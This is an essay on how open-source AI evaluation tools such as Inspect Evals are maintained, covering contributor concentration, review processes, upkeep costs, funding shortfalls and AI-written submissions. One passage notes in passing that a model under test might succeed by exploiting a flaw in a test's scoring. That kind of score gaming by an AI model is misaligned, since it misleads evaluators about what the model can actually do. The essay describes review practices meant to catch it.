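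The Gini coefficient is 0.54 for the harness and 0.56 for TransformerLens, not much above the 0.50 for employers of technical safety staff. These figures understate how much the tools depend on a few people. As with first authors on bias papers, only people with at least one contribution are counted, which limits the harness's coefficient to about 0.59.

Inspect depends most on its top two contributors, although the AI Security Institute pays staff to develop it. Relying on volunteers therefore doesn't fully explain why contribution to shared tools is concentrated. Someone who knows the code well can often make a change faster than they could explain it to a newcomer. Inspect had over 50 contributors in late 2024, when the institute announced Inspect Evals, and now has more than 240. If most of the new contributors contributed only once, as with the harness, they would barely reduce the top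 contributors' share.

Some one-time contributors aren't volunteers either. Four people with a single commit to the harness used Intel email addresses, and others used IBM, Red Hat and Meta addresses. Their employers presumably wanted the harness to work with their products.

These counts measure work only roughly. A commit can be a corrected typo or an entire new test, and the counts leave out the hours maintainers spend reviewing other people's changes. The tools therefore probably depend more on their maintainers than the shares indicate.

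Some people also work on several tools, which separate counts for each tool don't show. Anthony Duong lists 56 accepted changes to Inspect and related projects in *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*. He also maintains the interpretability tools SAELens, Neuronpedia and SAEDashboard, and an account that appears to be his ranks second among TransformerLens contributors.

### What it takes to accept one test

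Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe how they ran Inspect Evals in its first eight months. They organised volunteers into five-week cohorts, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. The volunteers rewrote tests from other people's papers to run on Inspect.

Each volunteer first wrote a plan covering the test's scope, scoring and verification. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan, and later a draft of the code. Volunteers then worked in pairs to try out each other's tests on part of the data.

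Reviewers also read records of the test runs. A model might fail because a tool it needs is broken, or succeed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and neither problem would be visible in the final score. Finally, a leading model's score on the new version had to be within 5% of the published one. Mismatches were fairly common because papers often left out settings, and somebody had to investigate each one.

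Chance alone can also cause a mismatch. To limit costs, contributors often ran only 10–20% of the questions or stopped at $100. Suppose a model's true score is 70% and a contributor runs 100 questions. The standard error, which measures how much the score varies by chance, is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

That is 4.6 percentage points, so an exact copy of the test would miss the published score by more than 5 points nearly a quarter of the time. Running more questions would reduce these false alarms, but somebody would have to pay for it.

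### Why upkeep is harder to sustain than new work

A test only has to be written once, but someone has to maintain it for as long as people use it. Suppose volunteers add 40 tests a year and each needs 15 hours of upkeep annually. The first year's tests require 600 hours a year. After three years, the 120 tests require 1,800 hours a year, roughly one full-time job, even if nobody adds more.

Tests need upkeep even when nobody changes them, because they rely on other software that changes. *Inspect Evals*, an autumn 2025 funding appeal by Arcadia Impact, the London organisation that maintained the collection, cites a Hugging Face update that stopped some tests from working. Other updates can change a test's results without anyone noticing. Maintainers also have to repeat their manual checks whenever someone changes a test.

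This work earns little credit. A researcher can publish a new benchmark, but rarely a paper about repairing someone else's. Abbas and colleagues published a paper based on their first eight months of maintenance, but they could hardly publish a similar one every year. Arcadia Impact argues that the people who write tests also have too little incentive to do slow quality checks, even though governments may later use the tests to assess a model before its release.

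The funding of Inspect Evals is some evidence that donors prefer new work, which McGregor also found with the AI Incident Database. Open Philanthropy paid to coordinate the volunteer cohorts, which added tests, while the UK AI Security Institute paid for development and maintenance. In 2025 Arcadia Impact asked the institute to fund 3.0 full-time equivalents, up from 1.5, but got 1.2 because of budget limits and a new tax requirement.

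The collection had meanwhile grown from over 70 tests in July to over 90 in September. The cut would have raised the number of tests per full-time worker from about 47 to 75. Arcadia Impact calculated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time, apparently per week, to answer more than 80% of requests on schedule, but it expected to have fewer than 45.

It asked donors for $50,000 to get through the next three months at about 3.0 full-time equivalents, and several small grants covered the whole amount. The $50,000 was less than 3% of Coefficient Giving's average grant in 2025. Marius Hobbhahn, who gave $10,000 of it, thought a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. One possible reason none had is that even a small grant takes some of a grantmaker's scarce time.

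### From unpaid to paid work

Some volunteers hope the work will lead to a job. In his funding proposal, Duong lists "career capital" among his goals, along with finding out whether the work suits him. Matt Fisher, a software engineer with 20 years of experience, began volunteering with Arcadia Impact's engineering group in July 2024. Since January 2025 he has been a paid contractor and the group's main senior engineer.

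By autumn 2025 Inspect Evals had a paid team of a manager, a technical lead and four engineers, most of them part-time. Jay Bailey, its head of technology and standards, has said that the developers were remote contractors and that a restructuring was under way. The collection therefore came to depend on a paid organisation, as MATS did after starting as a student side project.

Volunteers at the AI Incident Database could also become editors by submitting many good records. *Editor’s Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023) reports that half of the active editors in 2023 had earned their positions this way, although some editors were still volunteers.

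Paid work on shared tools can be very insecure. Duong received two grants of $10,000 and worked for seven months, five of them unpaid. The grants averaged less than $3,000 a month over that time, about a fifth of the $15,000 he would have needed to match an industry salary. The company Meridian Labs based two of its software packages on his work.

Companies also compete for the people who can do this work. One of Arcadia Impact's engineers, who had worked at Facebook, planned to spend four to eight hours a week on Inspect Evals while contracting for Anthropic. A volunteer who becomes good enough to review other people's code may soon find better-paid work that uses those skills.

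### Why Inspect Evals stopped accepting new tests

Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests on 8 May 2026. It had grown to more than 120 tests, and the maintainers had concluded they could not keep that many reliable in a single package, according to its *About the Register*.

Two problems had worsened as the collection grew. Tests in one package share much of the software they rely on, so an update that one test needs can break another. Pinning every test to a particular version of that software also causes conflicts. The maintainers also wanted to check each test thoroughly, which made submitting one slow and difficult.

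Authors now keep new tests in their own repositories and add an entry to a central register, which links to a specific version of the code. The existing tests remain available, and the maintainers still accept fixes for them.

The shortage of money may have contributed to this decision, but the maintainers give only technical and quality-control reasons. They also note that Helm, a project for installing software, moved its large shared collection to a similar system. More funding might therefore have only delayed the change.

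The register moves upkeep from the central team to each test's authors, who may stop fixing it when they graduate or change jobs. It also leaves more of the checking to users. In 2025 users were already complaining that they didn't trust some tests and had to check them themselves, which duplicated work. The maintainers plan to show which quality checks each registered test passes, so users may not have to do all the checking themselves.

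Contributor statistics will also be harder to interpret. Fewer people may contribute to the central collection even if volunteers write as many tests as before, because the new tests are in separate repositories. Anyone who counts only contributors to the central collection could mistake that drop for a loss of volunteers.

### AI-written submissions

Inspect Evals encourages contributors to use AI agents to write code. The maintainers think agents currently do best when they work with a person, so the *Technical Contribution Guide* requires a person to review and test AI-written code before submitting it. Contributors also have to write their own replies to human reviewers, because the maintainers don't want to talk to an AI that isn't labelled as one.

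A language model also reviews each proposed change before a maintainer does, so contributors can fix some problems first. For new entries in the register, Inspect Evals uses Claude to check that a test looks runnable, that its description matches the code, and that the code doesn't steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency. Contributors can appeal Claude's decisions to the maintainers, who can overrule it. Each submission can add at most ten tests.

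This probably saves time on routine checks, but the maintainers have not published figures on how their total workload has changed. AI also makes submissions easier to write. If it halved the review time per submission but tripled the number of submissions, the maintainers would spend 50% more time on review.

Contributing code also lets volunteers such as Fisher show that they could maintain a project. If agents write most of the simpler fixes, maintainers may get plenty of usable code but find it harder to tell which contributors understand the project well enough to take over.
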